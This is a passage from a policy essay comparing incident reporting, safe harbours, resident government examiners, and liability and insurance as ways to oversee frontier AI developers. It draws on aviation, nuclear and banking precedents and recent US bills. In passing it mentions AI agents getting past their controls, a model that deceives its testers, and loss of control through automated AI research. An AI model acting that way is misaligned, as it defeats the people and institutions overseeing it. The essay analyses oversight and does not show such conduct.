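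The Force also mixes reporting with enforcement, which ASRS was set up to avoid. Pilots began to trust ASRS after the FAA gave the reports to an agency that couldn't punish pilots. The Force's leaders include the chairman of the FTC, which can take companies to court, and Eastland reports that the FTC raised the threat of legal action against AI companies days after the accord. A company that reads the October statement and the November advice together can't be sure whether reporting will protect it or lead to an investigation.

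### Cost and duplication

Companies object that they already answer to too many authorities. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the American rules. A listed company must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data is exposed. The FTC can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. The state AI laws also require incident reports.

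A single break-in by an AI agent could therefore lead to half a dozen filings, each with its own deadline and definitions, while the engineers who understand the incident are still trying to contain it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must report causes that nobody has had time to establish.

Mandatory reporting would cost large developers a modest share of their revenue. If a developer paid ten people $300,000 a year each to answer regulators full-time, the $3 million would be 0.6% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold, and 0.03% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Taking engineers' time during an emergency is a more serious burden, but requiring only a short notice at first and a full account weeks later would reduce it. Legislators could also let one report satisfy several authorities, as the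 state laws partly do.

The existing rules overlap less than one might expect from the number of filings. Investors learn about the effect on the company, and customers learn whether someone has their data, but neither filing has to explain how the agent got past its controls. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if the behaviour has caused no breach, investor loss or consumer harm. Duplication is a good reason to merge the forms, but it doesn't justify leaving that gap.

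### Trade secrets and stolen files

Anthropic's refusal to give a parliamentary committee METR's unredacted findings shows how much companies value technical secrets. Their concern is strongest where a law requires publication, but regulators routinely read secrets without publishing them. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, sees how companies manufacture their medicines, and a federal official who discloses a trade secret without authority can go to prison. However, many people move between AI companies and the governments that oversee them, and they take their knowledge with them. A former official would still remember which training method worked, even if the law banned them from disclosing it.

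Security experts worry more about theft, and they have reason to. In January 2024 intruders broke into an online system that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to oversee chemical plants. It held the plants' security plans and their assessments of their own weaknesses, similar to the file that critics fear a government would build on AI companies. The agency found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, but warned the companies that the intruders might have seen these documents.

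Regulators can respond by collecting less, as Anderljung and colleagues advised. Knowing that 900 people can copy a company's model weights might help a thief choose a target, but a list of the company's unfixed vulnerabilities would show the thief how to get in. An official rarely needs to keep a copy of that list. She could read it at the company and record only whether it was complete and how quickly the company was fixing the vulnerabilities.

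If the danger of leaks is a reason to limit mandatory reports, it is also a reason to limit voluntary sharing, because a pool of known weaknesses that six companies exchange among themselves would be just as attractive to thieves.

### Fear of lawsuits

A report that describes what went wrong, and who knew about it, would be very useful to a lawyer suing the company. This gives companies a strong reason to word reports carefully or not write them at all. Uncertainty in American law probably strengthens that incentive. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the models. A company that can't tell whether it would be liable will often assume that it would be.

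*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, instead of new rules, to keep AI safe. This makes the problem harder to resolve, because lawsuits work better when injured people can find out what happened, but companies report more when injured people can't use the reports. The November advice concerned action by federal agencies, so a company that reported an incident under it could still face a private lawsuit or a case brought by a state.

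In 2022, Congress found a reasonable compromise for critical infrastructure by passing a law that combines mandatory reporting with legal protection for the companies that report. Once its implementing rules are in force, operators will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. A plaintiff can't use the report as evidence, and a regulator can't base an enforcement action only on what the report contains. Either can still prove the same facts from the company's logs, emails or witnesses. A company therefore gains nothing by keeping quiet about facts that would come out anyway, and loses little by reporting them.

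### What the First Amendment allows

The constitutional objection could stop an American mandate altogether. Courts have long let governments require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. But if a law makes a company express an opinion, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The government must then show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

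*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to reveal their views on contested political subjects. California agreed in February 2025 not to enforce it.

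*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which the same court decided a few weeks earlier, is closer to AI safety. It concerned a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children, and to give the assessments to the state on request. The court thought this requirement was probably unconstitutional too, because it made companies give an opinion on a controversial question. The state pointed out that the assessments were confidential, but this did not change the court's conclusion. A duty to explain why a model's remaining risks are acceptable looks similar to this requirement.

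Asking how many people can copy a model's weights looks much safer legally, because the answer is a number. So does asking whether the safety team recommended a delay, and who overruled it. Legislators could probably also reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to hand over existing test results and minutes instead of writing new explanations. A government might meet even the stricter test if it could show that a report was needed to prevent a catastrophe. Still, the reasons behind a design decision are among the hardest things to demand under American law.

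xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested the limits for training data. In December 2025 it sued to block California's separate law on documenting training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. A refusal at that stage doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional, but it does suggest that a company will have to show which secret a disclosure would destroy.

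The argument about compensation has a precedent in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that pesticide makers had given to the government. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property. The government could owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising to keep it secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A reporting law is therefore less open to compensation claims if it states from the start who may see each item and officials keep to those limits.

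### Keeping a report confidential

Under confidential filing, a company sends its report to named officials who may not pass it on. A public-records request from a journalist or competitor can force the report's release, so legislators usually add an exemption. Federal law already lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court held that this includes information a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government on an assurance of privacy. An explicit exemption, like California's for incident reports, leaves less room for dispute. The drawback of confidentiality is that the public can't see whether officials acted on the reports.

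Tiers of access, like those in Kolt and colleagues' scheme, reduce that drawback if one tier is open to the public. After a break-in at a developer, the public might learn the date and the type of failure, while a few officials with security clearance read the logs at the company's offices. But if the company decides which facts belong in which tier, it will tend to put embarrassing facts in the most secret one.

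Safe harbours go further because they change the legal consequences for the company. Some protect the act of sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyber threats in the way the law prescribes. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, noted in November that the Act was due to expire in December. Even if Congress renews it, it probably won't cover information about a model that deceives its testers without attacking anything. Other safe harbours keep a report out of court, as the 2022 law does, or waive a penalty, as the FAA does for pilots.

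### The price of candour

Waiving penalties can make companies less careful. In the earlier example, staying silent about an incident had an expected cost of 10.5, and reporting it with full immunity cost 5. Suppose the company could have prevented the incident with a precaution costing 8. Without immunity, it takes the precaution, because 8 is less than 10.5. With immunity, letting the incident happen and reporting it costs only 5, so the company skips the precaution, and the government gets a candid report about an incident that the company would otherwise have prevented.

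A milder form of this happened in aviation. The FAA has a separate programme that waives fines for airlines that disclose their own violations and correct them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several days. The agency proposed a $10.2 million fine only in 2008, after two of its inspectors had taken their concerns outside the agency. Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The disclosure gave the FAA the information it needed, but the friendly relationship that had encouraged the disclosure also made officials slow to act.

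A partial waiver can encourage companies both to report incidents and to prevent them. If the government reduced the penalty from 100 to 4 for companies that report, reporting would cost 9. A company that had an incident would report it, because silence would cost 10.5, and it would still try to prevent one, because the precaution costs only 8. Pilots lose the FAA's protection if they break rules repeatedly or on purpose. An AI safe harbour could likewise exclude deliberate violations, incidents that injured someone, and companies that report a weakness but don't repair it.

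There is a good case for fully protecting companies that report near misses. Near misses have hurt nobody, and outsiders are so unlikely to discover them that no realistic penalty for silence would make companies report them. For serious incidents, the amount of immunity a government must offer depends on how likely it is to find out by itself. If that chance is one in ten, the government could penalise a company that reports by no more than 5.5 before the company preferred silence. If the chance is one in five, the company would expect to lose 21 by staying silent, so the government could keep a penalty of up to 16 and still get the report.

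## The case for government examiners inside AI companies

An official who works in a company's offices is more likely to discover an incident than one who waits for the company to report it, so a government with such officials can offer less immunity and still get companies to report. In the invented example in which exposure costs a company 105, a government with an even chance of finding out on its own could penalise a company that reports by up to 47.5 and still get the report.

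People who want examiners inside AI companies also doubt that better incentives would make written reports sufficient. Companies leave things out, and even an honest company answers only the questions officials thought to ask. An examiner can follow up a surprising answer the same afternoon and talk to engineers about things they would never put on a form. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders in September that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments. They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

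### How resident inspectors work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and normally keeps at least two at each site. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice. On an ordinary day they might visit the control room, read the operators' logs, review the problems staff have recorded, and watch a repair or a safety test. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine subjects such as security. The inspectors report what they find but don't run the plant. The commission grades the findings by seriousness, and a plant with serious findings gets more inspections.

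Bank supervision relies more on documents and meetings. American regulators assign standing teams to the largest banks. A team reads internal risk reports and board minutes, questions executives, and reviews subjects such as lending or computer security in depth. If the team finds a weakness, it tells the bank to fix the problem, usually by a deadline. A bank that doesn't may get a formal order or a lower confidential rating, which can stop it from buying other banks. Banks can also show their supervisors legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, so a candid memo shared with a supervisor doesn't automatically become evidence for a plaintiff.

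An AI examiner with similar access could read the minutes of a developer's safety committee and ask the people who lost an argument what they had wanted. The European and American reporting schemes rarely collect this kind of information.

### A floor that can only rise

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an October 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies the banking model to AI. It would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The regulator would review the computing threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

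The blueprint's spending threshold is lower than the one in the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, that version required an annual independent audit only of developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company that spent $150 million a year on training and little else on development would therefore face examiners under the blueprint but no audit under the bill's first version.

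Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out that a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it and the computing power available to it. Examiners would therefore look at the whole developer.

Each developer would publish a safety framework on five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
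- cyberattacks;
- automated AI research and development;
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations by foreign states;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each risk, the company would explain in the framework how it tests for that risk and why those tests are enough, which results would trigger safeguards, and when it would notify the federal government. The company would also name an officer responsible for the framework. All of this would apply to models the company uses internally as well as those it releases.

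California already requires much of this, but it lets companies decide what level of safety is enough. Under the blueprint, the regulator would set binding minimum standards and update them at fixed intervals, using companies' published commitments, independent research and the examiners' findings. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if research produced a better method, but could never reduce the public's margin of safety.

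This would stop developers from weakening their promises when competition gets tougher. It would also make mistakes harder to undo. A regulator might struggle to prove that dropping a useless requirement was safe, because nobody can measure the margin of safety against a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

The rising minimum standard would also affect what companies choose to reveal. A company with a strong, cheap safeguard would gain by showing it to the regulator, because its rivals might then have to match it, but a company with an expensive safeguard might prefer to keep quiet in case the regulator required it permanently. Examiners would see both safeguards whether or not the companies disclosed them.

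### Following a plan and judging it

Americans for Responsible Innovation separates two things an examiner has to determine: whether a developer follows its published framework (compliance assurance) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy assurance). Company X, in the earlier example, promised only that a committee would "consider appropriate safeguards", so it would pass a compliance check even if the committee met for only ten minutes. It would probably fail an adequacy check before it had built anything dangerous.

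Federal testers would run the models, and a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks, would examine the company's practices. The testers might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing about it, while the standing team might find that the company had never run a test it had promised. Incident reports and whistleblowers could also prompt an extra examination.

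The government would do all of this work at first, because there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Such firms could join in three phases, separately for each kind of risk:

- In phase one, the government conducts every examination.
- In phase two, the government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine the developer.
- In phase three, the developer chooses one accredited verifier and the government assigns another.

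An official such as the commerce secretary would first have to certify that enough qualified verifiers existed. Even in phase three, the government would conduct some of the examinations itself, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work. It would never delegate judgements about adequacy.

A verifier that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to please it. The blueprint would cap the share of revenue a verifier could earn from any one developer, route fees through a fund run by the regulator, and require verifiers to rotate. If two examinations of the same company reached very different conclusions, the regulator would investigate. These rules seem well chosen, but the developer would still pick one of its verifiers and presumably avoid the strictest.

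Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the White House was considering a larger role for industry, through an independent regulator with industry input. FINRA, the model for the idea, is a private body funded by American brokers that writes and enforces rules for them. Verifiers under the blueprint, by contrast, could not write rules.

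### Seventy-two hours

If examiners saw an imminent danger that neither the standards nor the company's framework addressed, they would have to report it immediately. A senior official named in the statute could then order the company to stop developing a model, stop using it internally or withdraw it from customers.

An order issued at noon on Monday would lapse at noon on Thursday unless the government asked a court to extend it by then. If it did, the order would remain in force during a quick court review, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

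Americans for Responsible Innovation expects such orders to be rare, because each framework would already have to specify when the company must stop. But under the blueprint, further development or deployment should also halt while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute, and there is no deadline for resolving the dispute. An ordinary disagreement with an examiner could therefore delay a model for much longer than an emergency order, so Congress would need to add a time limit and an appeals process.

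### Quarterly filings on automated research

The blueprint adds a separate reporting duty for one subject, the automation of AI research. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. Listed companies in the United States already report to investors in a similar way. For example, a developer that discovered on Friday 4 December that its agents could run whole experiments unaided would have to file by Thursday 10 December if the change was material.

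The filings would cover four broad categories of research work, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight. They would rely on figures that an examiner could check:

- the share of computing power in each category that goes to AI systems working autonomously;
- the share of those systems' outputs that a person has examined.

Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, but only as a supplement. That limit is sensible because even METR, which had unusual access, got widely varying estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic.

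A company would also have to report whether human oversight was meaningful. Oversight is meaningful if people can and do step in before an AI system's work enters the wider research process, if they have enough time, information and resources to check the work, and if the company's procedures leave them in control of autonomous decisions. A high review rate can mean very little if reviewers lack time. An engineer who has to approve 960 changes in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, but the company could still truthfully report that a person had examined every output.

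Americans for Responsible Innovation gives three reasons for singling out automated AI research. First, it could speed up progress in every other dangerous area until models improved faster than the regulator could update its standards. Second, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so a government that waits will have less to observe. Third, researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI will produce runaway acceleration or stall, and most of the evidence is inside the companies, which have reasons to keep it private.

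The last reason is especially persuasive after Anthropic refused to show a parliamentary committee METR's unredacted findings. Under the blueprint, at least one government would have had figures on the same subject every three months. Most of the public would still see only summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual report combining the companies' data. Companies would be penalised for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone or for correcting an honest mistake.

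The word "material" is the weak point. The blueprint leaves the details to later rules, and until those exist, a company could decide that a series of small improvements never amounted to a material change and so didn't need to be reported. An examiner who attended research meetings would be harder to convince of that.

### Microsoft, Congress and the White House

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would still test their own models, and qualified outsiders would assess them too. Microsoft also wants limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as the systems become more capable and independent. For other dangerous capabilities, it wants laws that let governments respond in stages, from demanding more information to restricting access to computing power.

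Support from a large technology company makes mandatory testing look more practical, but testing covers less than resident examination. A government tester can learn what a finished model does but may never hear that the safety team asked for two more months. A test before release also comes too late for anything the model does while the company is using it internally.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned paper from November, goes further by proposing that federal examiners work inside the companies. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the models were being built. The paper compares them to the Pentagon staff who work in defence contractors' factories. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories, with required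 safeguards for each level.

The paper would keep examiners out of content moderation and business decisions, as a limit on their power.

Excluding business decisions from an examiner's questions could let a company avoid questions about a cut to its safety team's budget by calling it a business decision. Such a cut is one of the facts that outsiders find hardest to learn.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in early December. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on private verifiers instead. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident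 reports, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

| Proposal | Who examines | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Government teams, later with private verifiers | Emergency order for 72 hours, then a court decides |
| November framework | Federal examiners inside companies | None specified |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block a release |
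| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Release requires government approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Government can block dangerous models |
| Microsoft | Government testers, alongside companies and outside assessors | Restrictions that increase with the danger |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that a company hires and pays may learn a lot, but is less independent than a federal examiner.

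### Seeing a problem and acting on it

Examiners who spend years beside the people they supervise may come to share their view of what is normal. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks.

The nuclear industry also had a close call in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the damage developed, and rust had been clogging filters for years, but nobody had connected the signs. The commission had also let the plant postpone an inspection of the lid, and its inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced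 that decision.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 for a different reason. Supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. The Federal Reserve's review counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the number at similar banks.

Rotating examiners helps prevent capture. Nuclear inspectors must leave a site after at most seven years, and Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes rotating government teams and restricting moves between examiners and developers. But Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests that a regulator also needs deadlines that trigger a penalty without a new decision by the officials who know the company best. The bank's case is more encouraging for a government that mainly wants information, because the supervisors had most of it.

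### Staff and money

AI companies can pay skilled researchers far more than governments can. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, and argues that the government's main difficulty would be the volume of work rather than a lack of competence. That argument seems optimistic for the first few years, at least for tests of dangerous capabilities, which need people who know how to get a new model to perform at its best.

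Much of the other work needs different skills. An experienced security auditor can find out who is able to copy a model's weights, and a former bank examiner can tell whether a risk committee has any influence. A government could therefore start with security and organisation and add experts on model design as it found them.

The cost looks manageable. Placing 30 government examiners at each of six developers would cost $72 million a year, assuming $400,000 per examiner including overheads. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that a June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. If developers paid for their own examiners, each would owe $12 million a year. A fee based on spending would be fairer, because $12 million is 12% of the training budget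 of a company just above the blueprint's $100 million threshold but only 0.12% for one that spends $10 billion.

### Secrets that examiners carry

An examiner with full access is one more person who could steal a model or take a training method to a rival. Companies can reduce the risk of model theft by letting examiners test a model through a system that prevents copying. An examiner who later joins a competitor could still share training methods, as could any other official who had learned them. But because examiners work on site, the government would hold fewer files that could be stolen than it would under a detailed reporting law.

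Secrecy also keeps the public from learning about the problems examiners find. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors didn't know about its unresolved findings, because supervisors keep such findings confidential, partly to avoid starting a bank run. AI developers have no depositors, so that reason doesn't apply to them. A regulator could publish how many findings each developer had and how many were overdue, without describing the weaknesses themselves.

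### Power over a technology

Examiners would give the government another way to punish a company it disliked. On 27 August, a federal court found that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The court held that the Pentagon was retaliating against the company for insisting on safeguards against the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A hostile examiner could find fault with one safeguard after another, and each dispute might delay a release.

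Supporters can reply that the government already has this power and uses it without clear rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that President Trump has taken control of the release of new frontier models without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. A statute with published criteria and quick access to a court would improve on that.

Banks often do what their supervisors want without a formal order, because they will need the same supervisors' goodwill later. AI developers would probably respond to examiners in the same way. Courts can review orders, but they seldom learn of this informal pressure. Requiring examiners to put every request in writing would help, as would placing them in an agency with some independence from the White House, though Trump dismissed a member of the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025 without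 alleging misconduct.

Congress could also let examiners inspect AI companies without giving them the power to block releases. An examiner doesn't need that power to count the people who can copy a model's weights or to read a safety committee's minutes. A company would have less to fear from an official who could only record her findings and send them to the regulator and the congressional committees that oversee it.

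## The case for liability and insurance

An examiner has to learn how an AI company works, even if she can only record her findings. Supporters of liability and insurance think the government could do without most of that knowledge if companies had to pay for the harm they cause. In the earlier example of hidden action, a company skipped a worthwhile precaution because most of the harm would have fallen on strangers. If the courts made it pay for all the harm, it would take the precaution, and no official would need to know it existed.

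### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

- whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk;
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether anyone would sue it;
- how much each system costs to run.

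Developers know more than regulators, which favours liability, but how strongly depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes *x* for spending on care, *p*(*x*) for the chance of an accident and *h* for the harm. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, the company bears both parts of that sum, so it looks for the best level itself, and the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, the court has to work out the best level of care and then find out how much care the company took. A judge deciding whether a developer filtered its training data carefully enough needs the knowledge that regulators lack.

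Strict liability still relies on companies to judge their own risks accurately. It gives them a reason to investigate those risks, but a developer that underestimates a danger will spend too little to prevent it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suspects that the company most willing to race ahead also most underestimates the chance of disaster.

Whether anyone would sue depends on how easily the harm can be traced to a product. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers over chatbots that they said had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). The families knew who had suffered and which product to blame. After an attack with a biological weapon, investigators might never learn which model had helped the attacker, or whether any had. Shavell proposes raising damages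 to make up for the cases in which the responsible company escapes liability. If courts hold it liable only half the time, they should award twice the harm.

High legal costs reduce liability's cost advantage over regulation. Liability costs nothing to administer until someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to keep watch all the time. But Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. A case that paid victims $1 billion could therefore cost another $1 billion to run, which would pay for the 180 government examiners in the earlier example for almost 14 years.

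### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a company worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm. It can't lose more than it has, so it faces at most a tenth of the loss. A safeguard that cut this year's chance of the disaster from 2% to 1% would be worth $1 billion to society but at most $100 million to the company. If the safeguard cost $300 million, the company would skip it. Doubling the damages to $200 billion wouldn't change that decision, because the company would still have only $10 billion to lose.

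The leading developers are much richer than that. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, and finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves. Trout thought it would bankrupt most of the start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic, which investors valued at about $60 billion at the time. By the end of Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026, investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

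Liability could give the largest developers a strong reason to avoid harms costing a few billion dollars, including some of the catastrophes that California's SB 53 covers. It works much less well for the worst cases. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. Even a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay only about a ninth of that, and its shares would probably collapse before victims received any money.

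Shavell concluded that regulation should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment, and he did not recommend relying on liability alone for dangers of this kind. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

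### An insurer that the developers own

Insurance could make up for some of these weaknesses, because an insurer collects premiums before an accident and has a reason to prevent one. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, a Lawfare article by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards, have incidents peer-reviewed and pool safety research. They criticise the courts as slow and say that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three have a commercial interest in the subject. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, an AI insurance start-up (Insurance Journal, 2025), and Trout works there.

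A mutual is a non-profit insurer that belongs to its customers. In the version Trout describes, each developer would pay a premium based on its risks and its level of activity, and no single developer would control the board. If one member's accident costs the others money, the others have a reason to ask how that member protects its model weights. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a similar argument for shared liability, and points out that many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutuals even though they compete for clients.

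Some developers might not join voluntarily. An article in Lawfare notes that xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and an overconfident company may see no need for insurance. Trout would therefore require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including kinds that insurers normally exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure. A captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, would not meet this requirement because it is too close to the parent to act as a check on it. If the developers failed to set up a mutual, the government could make commercial insurers offer the cover jointly, at a higher price. At a premium of 10% of the maximum payout, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year.

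That cover would pay for only 2% of a $100 billion harm. The mutual's main benefit would be that someone with money at stake had to study the risk, and nuclear power offers some evidence that this helps. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. Only the insurers' estimate turned out to be within the right order of magnitude.

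American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the industry's liability, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and uses the results to set premiums. Serious incidents at American plants have become much rarer, but the plants also have federal resident inspectors, so it is hard to say how much the insurers contributed. Insurers have failed badly at pricing dangers they had not thought of. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, after which they limited cover for terrorism or stopped selling it.

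### Letting buyers and investors judge

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes that developers make standardised disclosures, which insurers would use to set premiums, auditors to check claims, buyers to choose products and investors to decide where to put their money. Insurance pricing can change behaviour; commercial property owners, for example, have replaced old roofs to get better rates.

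In one model, the value of an AI investment is *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*), where *E*(*X*) is the average return, *σ*(*X*) is how much the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital expects an AI system to bring in 100 on average, with a variation of 40, and its *λ* is 0.5. The system is then worth 80 to the hospital. If a better system, with test results to prove it, halves the variation, the value rises to 90. The developer can charge up to 10 more, so it gains by building the better system and publishing the results if doing so costs less than 10.

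The formula also shows that buyers and investors will neglect harm to other people. As Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, *E*(*X*) leaves out such harm unless someone deliberately adds it. A hospital will pay for a system that makes fewer mistakes with its patients, but has little reason to pay extra for one that is less useful to a terrorist. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Their headings for standard disclosures include training data, computing power, intended behaviour and adversarial testing, but none is devoted to how a company protects its weights or who can stop a release.

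Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the developer pays them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory liability insurance instead of verifiers that developers choose. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. The same article, as published by LawAI, describes a Connecticut pilot that relies on private verifiers instead. The state can approve up to five, and their certificates would help a developer defend itself in court. Like a safe harbour, this reduces the pressure of liability, but here the state gets only a verifier's opinion in return.

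### Insurers can't see inside either

An insurer can reward careful companies only if it can identify them. Suppose two developers each buy $2 billion of cover. The careful one has a 0.5% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, and the careless one has a 1% chance. An insurer that knew this would charge them $10 million and $20 million, before adding its own costs, so the careless company could save $10 million a year by improving. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both $15 million, so improving would save the careless company nothing. That company now has less reason to take care than it had without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Shavell notes that insurers in this position typically sell only partial cover, so that customers still bear some of the loss.

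Cyber insurers faced the same difficulty. They have kept their business profitable by basing premiums on rough indicators such as a company's size and sector, according to Trout. In AI, such premiums could discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but wouldn't reward it for better safeguards. Cyber insurers have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on long annual questionnaires. An AI insurer could similarly test a developer's models, but the tests wouldn't show how many people can copy the weights. The insurer would have to ask, and refuse cover to a developer that didn't answer.

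Insurance can even suppress information. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. Trout thinks the only real remedy is for governments to require transparency and assign liability more clearly, and calls SB 53 a step in the right direction. Courts can order a company to hand over its emails, but only after someone has sued, and a settlement may end the case before anyone outside the case learns much.

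Many insurers would rather not cover AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government interventions to build a market. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would cover the largest losses with federal reinsurance on top of mandatory private insurance and an industry pool. AI Frontiers suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Federal reinsurance and catastrophe bonds would both raise more money for victims. But if taxpayers or investors bear the loss, the developer has a reason to be careful only if they charge it more for taking bigger risks, which requires knowing what it is doing.

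More money doesn't help with harms that nobody can trace. Trout accepts that liability law struggles with harms that are spread over many people, appear slowly or have no clear cause. An insurer that expects no claims for such harms has no financial reason to prevent them.

### Who reads the reports and who writes the standard

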